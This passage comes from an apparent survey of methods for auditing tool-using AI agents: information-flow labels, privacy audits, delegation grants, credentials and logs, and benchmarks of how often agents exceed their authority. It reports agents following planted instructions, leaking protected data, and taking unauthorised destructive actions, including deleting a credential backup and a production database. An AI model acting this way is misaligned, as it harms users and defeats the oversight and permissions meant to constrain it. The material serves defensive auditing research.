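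To prevent this, Peters-Gill and colleagues pass instructions and labelled data between agents through separate channels. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately and 0.0% with separate channels. Ordinary attacks therefore rarely exploited the gap, but an attack designed to exploit it succeeded. In the invoice trace, the check at step 3 fails for the right reason only if the bank details keep their label through the delegation at step 2.

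### Which flows are proper

Somebody has to decide who may read the data. A common guide is contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It holds that sharing information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient may expect to share with a physician but not with a bank's loan officer.

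*PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists the five things that describe a flow in this theory: the sender, the recipient, the person the data is about, the type of data and the terms of transmission. At step 3 of the invoice trace, the chart agent sends a customer's bank details to an outside service, although the customer presumably supplied them for payments. A simple list of who may read the data leaves out the terms. An accounts clerk may read the bank details to issue a refund, but not to look up a neighbour. In 2006 Barth, Nissenbaum and co-authors expressed such norms in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, so code can in principle check a record of messages against the norms.

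Agents' norms are seldom that precise, so recent systems use a language model to apply them. *AgentPrivArena* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to turn what an agent read into records with the five fields. Before each outgoing message, the auditing model could let a piece of information through, replace it with something more general or block it. The paper compared three criteria on 389 tasks, with five models as the agent. Without an audit, the agents leaked protected information in 46.8% of tasks on average. The rate fell to 26.5% when the auditor checked for personal data about others, 19.7% when it checked whether each fact was necessary for the task, and 17.8% when it applied contextual integrity. The agents' messages remained about as helpful.

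The small gap between the last two figures may not mean much, because the tasks came from PrivacyLens, an older benchmark built around contextual integrity, and may have favoured that criterion. Looking only for personal data did clearly worse, probably because a fact can be sensitive without identifying anyone.

### How often agents leak

Guo and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and harness on 936 tasks across 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal. Each task has a "contract", hidden from the agent, that lists facts the agent may use and facts that must not reach certain recipients. These protected facts belong to 39 fixed types. A language model judged each fact from the viewpoints of people with strict, moderate and relaxed attitudes to privacy, and kept it only if all three objected to its disclosure. Further checks compared the contract with the text of a privacy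 law or regulation and confirmed that the agent could finish the task without the protected facts.

A model judge then read each trace and had to name the leaked value, the step and the destination. The table shows five of the 12 combinations.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Leaked in one run | Leaked in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
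| Claude Opus 5 in OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's toolkit | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's toolkit | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

These figures do not estimate how often agents leak in everyday use. Guo and colleagues worded the requests to tempt agents into including too much, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing. They also kept only the tasks on which a trial agent, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenClaw, had leaked something. The comparisons between agents and between harnesses are more useful. The agent that leaked least and the one that leaked most completed nearly the same share of tasks, and moving Claude Opus 5 to another harness raised its leakage by 11 percentage points.

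Leak rates also varied by type of data. On average, agents leaked 84.7% of the protected personal preferences and 76.5% of the booking details, but only 29.4% of social security numbers and 17.1% of credit card details. An auditor who searches outgoing messages only for card numbers would therefore miss the most frequent leaks.

### What a single trace can't rule out

If an outgoing message contains a customer's account number, one trace is enough to prove the leak. But a secret can also affect what the agent does without appearing in any message. Suppose the invoice table has a column of credit ratings that the team may not see, and the agent's summary lists customers with poor ratings first. The summary contains no ratings, but a colleague who knows how the agent orders customers could infer them from the list.

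Labels can miss this kind of leak as well. Garby and colleagues found a case in CaMeL. In simplified form, a program sets a marker to "rich" and clears it if the account balance is low. When the balance is high, the line that clears the marker never runs, so nothing labels the marker as secret. The program can then email an outsider if the marker is still "rich".

Noninterference, a standard idea in computer security since the 1980s, would exclude all such leaks. Let O(p, s) be the outward calls an agent makes when its public inputs are p and the secret is s. A deterministic agent satisfies noninterference if O(p, s₁) = O(p, s₂) for every p and every pair of secrets. Because this condition concerns pairs of runs, no single trace can establish it. Clarkson and Schneider (2010) called such requirements hyperproperties, which are judged on whole sets of traces, unlike ordinary properties, which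 are judged on each trace separately.

Because language models choose their words partly at random, two runs can differ even when the secret is the same. Garby and colleagues therefore compare the probabilities of the possible results, P₁ with one secret and P₂ with the other. The difference between them is

Δ = ½ Σ |P₁(o) − P₂(o)|,

where the sum covers every result o that an outsider could observe. Full noninterference requires Δ to be zero. Garby and colleagues prove a slightly weaker guarantee for programs in their language that don't use endorsement, which lets a secret affect whether a run finishes. Under it, Δ can't exceed the average of the two probabilities that a run never finishes. If those are 2% and 4%, Δ is at most 3%.

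FIDES offers a weaker guarantee than full noninterference. This guarantee, called explicit secrecy, prevents secret values from being copied into public places but allows them to influence which calls the agent makes. Costa and colleagues argue that full noninterference would in effect forbid any publicly visible call once the agent may have read a secret, a restriction few useful assistants could work under.

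### Changing only the secret

An auditor can still test for noninterference by experiment. A stored trace isn't enough, because the agent has to run again in a copy of its working environment:

1. Choose a secret and a believable alternative, such as a good and a poor credit rating for one customer.
2. Keep the request, the model, its settings, the tools and all other data the same.
3. Run the agent many times with each version, restoring the environment between runs.
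4. Compare only the outward calls, including their recipients, contents and order, and whether they happen at all.
5. Run a second batch with the first version, to see how much the results vary when the secret stays the same.

Exact comparison of free text would find a difference in almost every pair, so the auditor should decide beforehand what to count. For the credit ratings, this might be whether the customer comes first in the summary. Suppose that happens in 20 of 100 runs with the good rating and 70 of 100 with the poor one, while the repeat batch with the good rating gives 24. Chance could easily explain the difference between 20 and 24, but not the one between 20 and 70. For this one observation, Δ is about 0.5. A colleague who thought the two ratings equally likely could guess the right one from a single summary about 75% of the time.

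A test that finds no difference provides weaker evidence. With 100 runs of each version, chance can produce a difference of about 14 percentage points when the true rate is near one half. Reducing that margin to one point would take roughly 19,000 runs of each. The result also covers only the secrets and observations the auditor chose, so another customer's rating might still affect something nobody counted.

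If the test finds a difference, the outward calls depend on the secret, but that dependence may be acceptable. For example, the manager may want customers with poor ratings at the top so that the team calls them first. The company then has to decide whether the team may learn that much about the ratings.

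## The case for auditing the chain of delegated authority

Labels can show that an accounts clerk may read a customer's bank details, but not who had the right to send them or why. Suppose two agents email the same details to the same clerk, one because the manager wants to issue a refund and the other because it followed a planted note. People who audit delegation think nobody can judge either email without knowing whose authority the agent was using. They want to tie every tool call to a grant, which is a record of what somebody allowed an agent to do, and every grant to the person or organisation it came from.

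### The confused deputy

This problem is much older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story about a compiler on a shared computer at the company Tymshare. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own system directory, so its operators had given it permission to write any file there, and the billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the company lost its billing information.

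According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. It was supposed to use its operators' authority to write statistics and the user's authority to write debugging output. An audit of the compiler's own permissions would not have flagged the write that did the damage.

Checking file names would not have solved the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users could legitimately write there. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The user would then have had to supply a capability for the billing file, and an ordinary user presumably didn't have one.

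An agent is in the same position as the compiler whenever it reads a stranger's email while holding its user's permissions. Delegation makes the confusion worse because each agent passes both authority and text to the next.

### Five unsafe delegations

An agent may hand over too much authority when it delegates a task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives the example of a retrieval agent that receives a summarising task and inherits permission to write. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) ran a scripted agent in LangGraph and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. None of these three common toolkits for building agents limited what a delegate could do unless the developer added the limits. However, none of the toolkits is presented as an authorisation system, and Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product that limits what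 delegates can do.

Authority can also last too long. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a delegate may start queued work after the user has cancelled the task, and the delegate's access may still be valid.

Sending a delegate too much data is a separate fault from giving it too many permissions, because a delegate with modest permissions can still receive a sensitive attachment. In an article for the technology publisher O'Reilly, a developer of delegation credentials describes a bank's planning agent that asks another agent for charts. The second agent doesn't need figures for individual accounts, but it may receive them with the task. Step 2 of the invoice trace has the same fault.

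A user's prohibition can get lost when one agent delegates to another. If a user says "don't contact the customers" and the first agent omits this from the task description, the delegate can email a customer without breaking any instruction it received. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which tools that condense an agent's history kept only 17% of the user's constraints on average. Extracting the constraints separately preserved most of them. Those tests did not involve delegation, but an agent that writes a short brief for another agent has to condense in much the same way.

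Finally, an agent may pass on untrusted text as an instruction. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' three-agent system, the messaging agent obeyed a planted instruction because it arrived in a request from the coordinating agent. Memory can have the same effect. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of "authority collapse", in which a system merges its stored notes and keeps a claim but drops the limits that came with its source. The collapse occurred in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system. Storing an authority label with each note eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

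### Computing what a delegate may do

The attenuation rule says that a delegate may receive no more authority than its delegator holds. If G₀ is the user's own authority and G₁, G₂ and so on are the limits set at each later stage, the authority left at stage n is

Aₙ = G₀ ∩ G₁ ∩ … ∩ Gₙ.

An action is authorized only if every grant in the chain allows it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) uses a rule of this form, in which each handoff passes on only the permissions that both the delegator's scope and the receiving agent's role allow. The surrounding software calculates this scope, since an agent that has read a planted instruction can't be trusted to limit itself.

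Suppose the company in the invoice trace had recorded the limits below. The table covers only the data and the outside destinations.

| Limit | Data | Outside destinations |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's own authority | Names, amounts, due dates, bank details | Chart service, bank |
| Manager's grant to the office agent | Names, amounts, due dates, bank details | Chart service |
| Chart agent's role | Names, amounts, due dates, bank details, sales figures | Chart service, map service |
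| Subtask: chart the overdue amounts by month | Amounts, due dates | Chart service |

The first three rows each include all four kinds of invoice data and the chart service. If the office agent adds no limit of its own, the chart agent therefore has no more authority than its delegator. Sending the bank details to the chart service at step 3 then passes the check, because the attenuation rule prevents authority from growing but doesn't require anyone to reduce it.

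Adding the fourth row leaves only amounts and due dates. Step 2 now fails because the office agent attached names and bank details that the subtask doesn't need. Step 3 fails for the same reason, although the chart service is a permitted destination.

The table also doesn't record which data may go where, because it lists data and destinations in separate columns. The manager may need to send bank details to the bank and amounts to the chart service, but the table would also allow bank details to go to the chart service. Recording permitted pairs, such as "bank details to the bank", would exclude that combination from the first row onwards, and no later intersection could add it.

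Tran-Truong and colleagues also check data and destinations separately, but their grants cover more. Each grant specifies a purpose, the permitted data labels, operations and destinations, and how many further handoffs may follow. A delegate's grant must have a purpose within that of its delegator's grant, permit only labels, operations and destinations that the delegator's grant permits, and allow fewer further handoffs. Withdrawing a grant also withdraws every grant made from it. For each movement of data, an auditor should be able to trace an unbroken chain of grants from the acting agent back to the user. All the grants must have been active at the time, and the acting agent's grant must cover the action.

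In the main example, a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract, and the first agent delegates the formatting to a second agent. A planted clause tells the formatter to send parts of the contract to an outside address. The formatter's grant allows it to return text only to the user, so the monitor refuses to let it send them. The monitor would also refuse if the first agent tried to add the outside address to the formatter's grant.

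Tran-Truong and colleagues tested the monitor with two openly available models on 45 attacked cases. One model proposed the action the attacker wanted in 42 cases and the other in 44, and the monitor blocked every such action. In 90 longer runs, it reduced the leakage rate from 84.4% to 20%, and the agents still completed their tasks.

They also prove a limit on the method. If a delegate may send data to a place that outsiders can observe, a monitor that ignores the data's content and amount can't prevent a leak there. A formatter with permission to post a summary on a public page could post the whole contract under the same label. Somebody would still have to check the content, as the privacy audits in the previous section do.

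### Why ordinary logs don't show which grant applied

These calculations require the auditor to know which delegation each call belonged to. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, argue that ordinary logs can't in general show this. Both work at Splunk, a Cisco company that sells software for collecting and searching logs, so they have a commercial interest in better logs.

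In the counterexample, two delegations to the same agent overlap in time. The log contains six events with two trace identifiers, A and B, which monitoring software uses to group causally linked operations.

| Event | Action | Trace identifier | Delegation, if grouped by trace | Delegation, if grouped by tool | Another possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read a Drive file | A | First | First | First |
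| 2 | Read Slack | B | Second | Second | Second |
| 3 | Read another Drive file | A | First | First | Second |
| 4 | Read a Confluence page | B | Second | Second | Second |
| 5 | Post to Slack | B | Second | Second | Second |
| 6 | Write a Drive file | A | First | First | First |

Grouping by trace and grouping by tool give the same answer for every event, because the three Drive events are the same three events that make up trace A, although Mishra and Sharad present the two groupings as conflicting. The last column corrects the example. The log would look the same if the agent had read the second Drive file for the Slack post. If that file contained salaries and only the first delegation covered salaries, the auditor's verdict on event 3 would depend on a fact the log doesn't contain.

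The general proof doesn't rely on the faulty example. It treats a log as a list of events, their causal links and details such as the time, user and tool, none of which identifies the delegation an event belongs to. With two delegations and six events, there are 2⁶ − 2 = 62 ways to assign the events so that each delegation has at least one. All 62 produce the same log, so nobody can tell from the log which one is right.

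This result is nearly true by definition, since the proof assumes that the log has no field from which an auditor could infer the delegation. Real logs sometimes have one. If the delegations came from two users and each event records the user, the auditor can tell the delegations apart. The result matters most when one user gives an agent several overlapping tasks, which is a common way to use an assistant.

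A better record of causes wouldn't fix this, because events can share a cause without sharing authority. One delegation may lead to parallel searches and later retries that monitoring software records as unrelated. A single chain of causes can also pass from one delegation to another when an agent hands on part of its task. In Mishra and Sharad's simulations, the events of a delegation with parallel subtasks were split into a median of 35 causally separate groups, and those of a delegation with many retries into 55. Grouping events by trace identifier recovered a median of only 6% of each delegation's events in the first simulation and 4% in the second. In a third simulation, with several cooperating agents, each delegation's events stayed in one group, and grouping by trace identifier usually recovered them all.

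Grouping events that happened close together recovered nearly all of a delegation's events in every simulation. But this measure doesn't penalise a method for including events from other delegations, so broad groupings get inflated scores.

Mishra and Sharad derive four requirements for a usable record:

1. Every event carries a lasting identifier for the delegation it ran under.
2. The record stores authority separately from causes, so that one delegation can cover several traces and one trace can contain several delegations.
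3. The record links each delegation to the one it came from, so that an auditor can retrieve a task together with everything passed on from it.
4. Different tools describe actions and resources in the same terms, such as "read", "write" and "share".

Their "common information model" turns these requirements into log fields. Each event must have a time, an event identifier, a delegation identifier, the user, the agent, the tool and the type of action. The parent delegation is optional, although the third requirement depends on it whenever an agent delegates further. A gateway between the agents and their tools creates and attaches the delegation identifiers, because a compromised agent could attach a false one. If a call arrives without a delegation, the gateway records it as unbound. In a small trial, this added 247 bytes per event and less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls.

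These fields guarantee perfect reconstruction, but only for calls that pass through the gateway. An agent that reaches a service by another route leaves no event, although an auditor with a list of expected tools may notice that one has no logged events. Someone could also split a suspicious job into many small delegations, which the auditor would have to search for by user. Mishra and Sharad add that the model only attributes actions. If a planted instruction makes an agent share a file, the log correctly ties the call to the user's delegation but doesn't show whether the user wanted the file shared.

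### Credentials that carry their own limits

A log can record a grant of authority, but the service that receives a call also needs a way to check that grant. One solution is to write the limits into the credential the agent presents. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a credential that any holder can restrict further but nobody can widen.

It relies on HMAC, a function that uses a secret key to compute a short tag for a message. Nobody can compute the tag without the key or recover the key from the tag. In their example, a storage service has a secret key K and issues a credential containing a random number r. Its holder adds a limit on which blocks of data it covers, and then another that allows only reading:

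T₀ = HMAC(K, r)

T₁ = HMAC(T₀, "blocks 100 to 500")

T₂ = HMAC(T₁, "read only")

Each credential contains the random number, the list of limits and only the latest tag. A delegate with T₂ can add another limit by using T₂ as the next key, but it can't remove "read only" because that would require T₁. When the delegate makes a request, the service recomputes the tags from K and checks that the request meets every limit. An office agent could use this method to restrict its credential to amounts and due dates before passing it to the chart agent.

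*CAPMAS* (2026) applies macaroons to groups of agents, partly because each agent can narrow a credential without contacting the issuer. But only the service with the secret key can verify an ordinary macaroon, which is a drawback for an auditor. *AgentCap* (2026) instead requires the delegator to sign every handoff. Its verifier works back from the last agent to the original grant, checking that each signature is valid, that each grant stays within the one before it, and that no grant has been withdrawn. It repeats these checks each time because the chain may have become invalid since the last check.

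A credential should also identify the person at the start of the chain. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three linked tokens that extend existing standards for signing in to websites. One identifies the user and another identifies the agent. The user signs the third, which refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and until when.

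They also suggest a procedure for handoffs between agents. A project-management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data and describes the user's limits in ordinary language. The accounting agent restates those limits precisely, for example as read-only access to two columns of a named dataset, and the user or the first agent approves them. The exchange leaves a record that an auditor can compare with the later calls. Approval by the first agent is weaker evidence, though, because a planted instruction may already have misled that agent.

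Companies can't yet buy all of this as a standard product. *AI Identity* (2026) found in April that no production-ready standard lets every service along a chain of agents trace a request back to a person. Dantuluri and Sundi reached a similar conclusion in August. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, can restrict a credential to one server, but it doesn't narrow the credential's permissions at each handoff between agents.

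A valid credential proves only that someone with the right key issued the grant and that later holders stayed within its limits. The grant itself may be wrong. South and colleagues propose having a language model turn the user's words into precise rules for the user to review, but they acknowledge that the model may misread the request or be influenced by planted text, and that the user may miss the error. The wrong party may also be using the credential. Dantuluri and Sundi built a system that ties each credential to one agent's identity, and it rejected all 200,000 forged or altered credentials they tried. But a stolen credential worked when the thief could also present the victim's identity.

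The credential also does not show why the agent made the call. Dantuluri and Sundi simulated 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised delegate could take all of them if it held its delegator's full credential, but an average of only 1.5 if it held a narrowed one, exactly what its subtask allowed. Narrowing the credential greatly reduces the possible damage, but an attacker could still misuse the remaining actions with a valid credential.

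### Testing whether a delegate does what it declares

An agent often chooses a delegate based on the delegate's description of itself. In the Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for communication between agents, this description is called an agent card. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) introduces AgentTrust, an open-source tool that tests whether an agent's behavior matches its card.

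AgentTrust reads the card and generates three kinds of request. For an agent that reports current weather, one request might ask about the weather in Paris, which the agent should answer. Another might ask it to schedule a meeting, which it should refuse. The third kind, the near miss, is the most revealing. An example is asking how much snow Boston got last winter, which is a question about weather but requires historical data that isn't listed on the card.

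A language model scores each answer from 0 to 1. If the tester has access to the agent's trace, AgentTrust also compares the tools the agent called with those it normally uses for requests within its declared scope. Using a declared tool on a request the agent should have refused halves the score for that answer. Answering a weather question from memory reduces the answer's score to zero. A single call to an undeclared tool reduces the agent's entire trust score to zero.

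The trace matters most when an agent calls an undeclared tool and then politely refuses the request, because someone who read only the answer would give the agent a high score.

Red Hat reports that violations cluster around near misses, but gives no figures for how many agents it tested or how often AgentTrust was right. AgentTrust handles only single exchanges. It may also misjudge agents with dozens of tools, because the test requests may never trigger some legitimate tools. Red Hat also warns that the scoring model may share the tested agent's weaknesses.

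For the invoice task, a test like this could have shown that the chart agent sends its input to an outside service. The company could then have declared that service on the card, or chosen another agent, before anybody attached bank details. But a good test result wouldn't show what the agent did at step 3.

### Checks at each handoff

Shah and Kathrotia recommend recording the task, the data with its labels and sources, the authority passed on, and the result returned. Their records also cover events such as memory writes and approvals. They tested the records on 240 simulated runs, half of them with planted faults. Checking the records with ordinary code caught 91.7% of the faults with no false alarms, compared with 16.7% using only a log of tool calls. They planted the kinds of faults their records were designed to expose, so the gap would probably be smaller elsewhere.

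The table combines their fields with the other requirements above and applies them to step 2 of the invoice trace.

| Question for the auditor | Invoice trace, step 2 |
|---|---|
| Does a chain of grants connect the delegate to the user? | The auditor needs evidence that the manager's grant let the office agent delegate |
| Did the delegate receive only authority its delegator held and the subtask needed? | A chart of monthly totals needs amounts and due dates |
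| Did the attached data fit the grant and keep its labels? | The names and bank details did not fit |
| Did every relevant prohibition reach the delegate? | A ban on sending bank details outside should appear in the chart task |
| Did any instruction come from untrusted text? | The planted note arrived at step 4, so it did not cause this handoff |
| Was every grant in the chain, and any approval it relied on, still valid when the delegate acted? | The auditor needs the times of the grants and of the call at step 3 |
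| Did the result come back with its source recorded? | The chart came from an outside service |

Ordinary code can answer most of these questions if the harness has recorded the grants. Finding a lost prohibition is harder because the first agent may have reworded it, so Shah and Kathrotia use a language model for that comparison. The eight-step trace contains no grants, so an auditor who takes this view couldn't clear steps 2 and 3 without first asking the company what it had allowed the office agent to pass on.

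## The case for judging actions by what the user authorised

A chain of grants shows that someone gave an agent access to a tool, but not that the user wanted the agent to use it on this occasion. Emily had given her agent permission to manage her mail, but it deleted promotional emails when she had asked only for suggestions. No data left her account, and no planted note misled the agent.

Zhang and colleagues would still report a violation. They take this standard from the law of agency, where staying within the assigned scope is the agent's most basic duty, even if a breach does no harm. They add that users may have to answer for what their agents do, particularly at work.

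An agent that deletes a few promotions without asking may have avoided doing damage only by luck, though auditors may be right to give such cases low priority. Next time it could delete a contract, unless it is more careful when more is at stake. Zhang and colleagues' tests give some evidence on whether agents are.

### The authorisation contract

Zhang and colleagues describe each task with an authorisation contract, A = (I, C, O):

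- I is the instruction, in the user's own words.
- C is a list of completion criteria, any one of which is enough to show that the agent finished the task.
- O is a list of out-of-authorisation actions, which the agent could take during the task but the user hasn't agreed to.

The auditor then makes two separate judgements about the whole trace. The agent completed the task if the trace satisfies at least one criterion in C, and it exceeded its authority if it performed at least one action in O. A run can therefore contain a violation whether or not the agent completed the task.

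In one example, a user asks an agent to find out why a program won't compile and lets it consult a forum. The agent uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, then reports the correct fix to the user. The report satisfies the completion criterion, but the post is an out-of-authorisation action, whether or not anyone reads it, because the user never agreed to let the agent write on the forum.

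A contract for the invoice task might look like this:

| Part | Entry | What the trace shows |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Summarise the overdue invoices and share the summary with my team" | The manager's request |
| Completion criterion | The team can open a summary of the overdue invoices | Unclear, because no step shows that the team received the link |
| Out-of-authorisation action | Sending customers' bank details outside the company | Happened at step 3 |
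| Out-of-authorisation action | Giving anyone outside the team access to the summary | Happened at step 6 |
| Out-of-authorisation action | Changing or deleting an invoice | Did not happen |

The agent exceeded its authority at steps 3 and 6, even if the chart service deleted the rows at once and no outsider ever opened the link. The manager's "yes" at step 7 doesn't authorise step 6, because it came afterwards and the question mentioned only the team. At step 5 the agent tried to share the file with an outside address, but the system refused. That attempt counts as a violation only if the contract forbids trying to give access as well as giving it, so whoever writes the contract should settle this beforehand.

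Completion is harder to judge. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the model that judges completion may accept an agent's closing message as evidence if the message explicitly reports the outcome. A message such as "Shared with your team" would probably be accepted. An auditor of a real run should look for a record that the team received the link.

### From 44 real cases to 6,864 runs

Zhang and colleagues built the AuthorizationBench benchmark to measure how often agents exceed their authority. They collected 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its user's instruction, from sources such as forums, news reports, legal documents and research papers. They turned each case into a task with a contract, then produced 242 variants by changing the setting, the possible harm or the pressure on the agent. Together, the 286 tasks cover ten areas, including healthcare, finance and software development.

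Each task contains a pressure that might lead the agent to do something the user hasn't authorised. Some pressures come from the user, such as a vague instruction, or an old one that no longer applies but is still in the agent's memory. Others come from the agent's surroundings: the permitted route may take more steps than a forbidden shortcut, or somebody without authority may make the forbidden action sound reasonable. Only two of the 14 kinds of pressure are malicious: a planted command, and a forged document such as a fake approval.

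The test environment leaves the forbidden action technically possible, to test whether the agent holds back by itself. The agent can finish the task without that action. The run continues after the agent completes the task, since it may overstep afterwards. A language model plays the user and replies only when the agent contacts it. It accepts proposals that fit the instruction and refuses anything on the forbidden list, but it never warns the agent unprompted.

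Zhang and colleagues ran all the tasks with four models, each at low and high reasoning effort, in three harnesses. This gave 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the traces using server logs and copies of the files. A human annotator who hadn't seen its verdicts checked 100 runs and agreed with it on completion in all 100 and on authorisation in 97.

### How often the agents overstepped

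The agents exceeded their authority in 1,315 runs, or 19.2%.

| | Stayed within authority | Exceeded authority |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 5,118 | 1,209 |
| Did not complete it | 431 | 106 |

The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's toolkit. Configurations that completed more tasks were no more or less likely to overstep. In one of the failed runs, a user asked for this quarter's target figure, which was in the agent's workspace. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the home directory outside that workspace and read a private finance file before it ran out of steps.

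If an agent does only what the user authorised in one run, that is weak evidence that it will do so in the next. When Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration, the agent overstepped at least once in 24.3% of the sets of three runs.

More reasoning barely changed the overall rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort, but it affected some models in opposite ways. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%, and both changes are hard to attribute to chance. A company can't assume that paying for more reasoning will keep an agent within its authority.

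To test whether agents are more careful when more is at stake, Zhang and colleagues compared 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the forbidden action would do direct harm, such as losing money or exposing private data. The agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the action would do direct harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that chance could explain. This weakens the sceptic's case for ignoring harmless violations, because the agents showed little sign of overstepping only when it would do no harm. An audit that looked only for damage would also have missed the 36.6% of violations that occurred in tasks where the forbidden action did no direct harm.

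Another 87 pairs compared ordinary pressures with malicious ones. The agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under malicious injection, and all four models overstepped more often under ordinary pressure. This may be partly because developers have worked hard to make models resist planted instructions. However, the malicious tasks used fixed texts, and an attacker who adapted to the agent might succeed more often. Still, the result shows that an auditor who searches traces only for planted instructions will miss many violations.

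These rates don't predict how often agents overstep in everyday use. Zhang and colleagues built the tasks from known failures and put pressure on the agent in every one, which probably raises the rates. Runs were also limited to five minutes and 35 turns, so they couldn't reveal problems that develop over days.

### Agents that asked first

In 2,182 runs, the agent consulted the simulated user before completing the task. It exceeded its authority in 14.0% of these runs and 21.6% of the others. For every model and harness, the rate was lower when the agent consulted the user. After adjusting for model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area, Zhang and colleagues found that the odds of a violation were 40% lower when the agent had consulted the user.

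This is only an association, because the agents chose when to ask. The adjustment doesn't account for differences between individual tasks. Some instructions may be so plainly ambiguous that an agent both asks about them and takes more care, and any benefit from the extra care would then look like a benefit of asking.

The order of events is another problem, because an agent may ask a question before completion but after the violation. Of the 313 runs with both a violation and a question, 214 had questions only after the first violation. The invoice agent, for example, opens the file to anyone at step 6 and asks about sharing at step 7. Such late questions can't prevent the first violation, but most still count towards the rate for agents that asked. The comparison might therefore understate the value of asking in time, even if differences between tasks exaggerate it.

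The simulated user also knew the forbidden list and refused everything on it. A real manager may answer late or approve something without reading it properly. Researchers could measure the effect of asking by running the same tasks with and without a way to reach the user, ideally with real people answering.

### When the prompt states the boundary

Users can also tell the agent what it may and may not do before it starts. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested how much this changes the behaviour of agents that write and run code. They call an action overeager if the prompt doesn't authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a place listed as sensitive.

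In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files, two project files and an old backup with the only copy of some production credentials. A cautious agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files.

The benchmark, OverEager-Gen, detects such actions with ordinary code. Each scenario has several "traps", which are tests such as whether the backup still exists at the end. To check that a scenario could tell careful agents from careless ones, Qu and colleagues first compared three scripted patterns of behaviour. If T is the set of traps that each pattern triggers, the scenario had to satisfy

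T(cautious) ⊆ T(moderate) ⊆ T(overeager),

and the overeager pattern had to trigger at least one trap that the cautious one avoided. It also had to be possible to finish the task without triggering any trap. In the end, 500 scenarios qualified, and Qu and colleagues used them for about 7,500 runs with four coding agents and six models. The share of overeager runs ranged from 0.2% to 27.7%, depending on the combination.

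A smaller set of 76 scenarios tested the effect of stating what the user consented to. Each scenario had two prompts that differed only in whether they included this statement. The table shows how often Claude Code was overeager with each of three models.

| Model in Claude Code | Scope stated | Statement removed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

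The agents mostly respected boundaries stated in the prompt but were worse at inferring them from the task. This offers users some reassurance, since they can easily add a sentence or two to a prompt. Test designers should be more cautious. If the prompt says what the agent may touch, the test measures whether the agent follows that statement, and a good score provides little evidence of how it will behave when someone just types "clean up this folder". Auditors should be equally careful about using clean traces from precise requests as evidence that an agent is safe when it usually receives vague ones.

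The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The rise from 0.0% to 17.1% is 13 scenarios out of 76. Qu and colleagues picked the scenarios by hand and regard the result as an upper limit. When they repeated part of the test with another random seed, MiniMax-M2.7's rate without the statement was 6.6%, compared with 21.1% in the original run.

In the set of 500 scenarios, which also varied the wording, files and distractions, Claude Code with GLM-4.6 was overeager in 11.8% of runs when the prompt explicitly put things out of scope and in 14.4% when it gave no indication. That difference could be due to chance. Stating the boundary probably helps a lot in some situations and hardly at all in others.

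### When the instruction leaves something out

A statement of scope can cover several things, some of which matter more than others. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varies them separately in UnderSpecBench, a benchmark of 69 kinds of software operations task, such as deleting old code branches or rolling back a release. The paper describes a real incident in which an agent, reportedly working on a company's test system, deleted the company's production database and backups because nothing in the instruction confined it to the test system.

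Each kind of task has 32 prompts, making 2,208 in all. The prompts vary in how clearly they state the action and how precisely they identify its target. They also vary in the "blast radius", meaning whether a mistake would affect a contained system or a shared one. The environment and the correct action stay the same, so any difference in behaviour comes from the wording.

Code compares the system before and after each run. Safe Success means the agent carried out the intended action and nothing else. Wrong Target means it acted on something the user didn't intend, and OverScope means it did something broader or more destructive than necessary. One run can be both Wrong Target and OverScope. If the agent doesn't act, a language model classifies its final message as a question, a refusal or a deferral, such as a plan it never carried out.

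Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of model and harness, with approval prompts switched off. Across the combinations, the agents overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. The paper's abstract presents this as a share of all runs, but in its results that share is 27.0% to 46.3%, because the agents often took no action.

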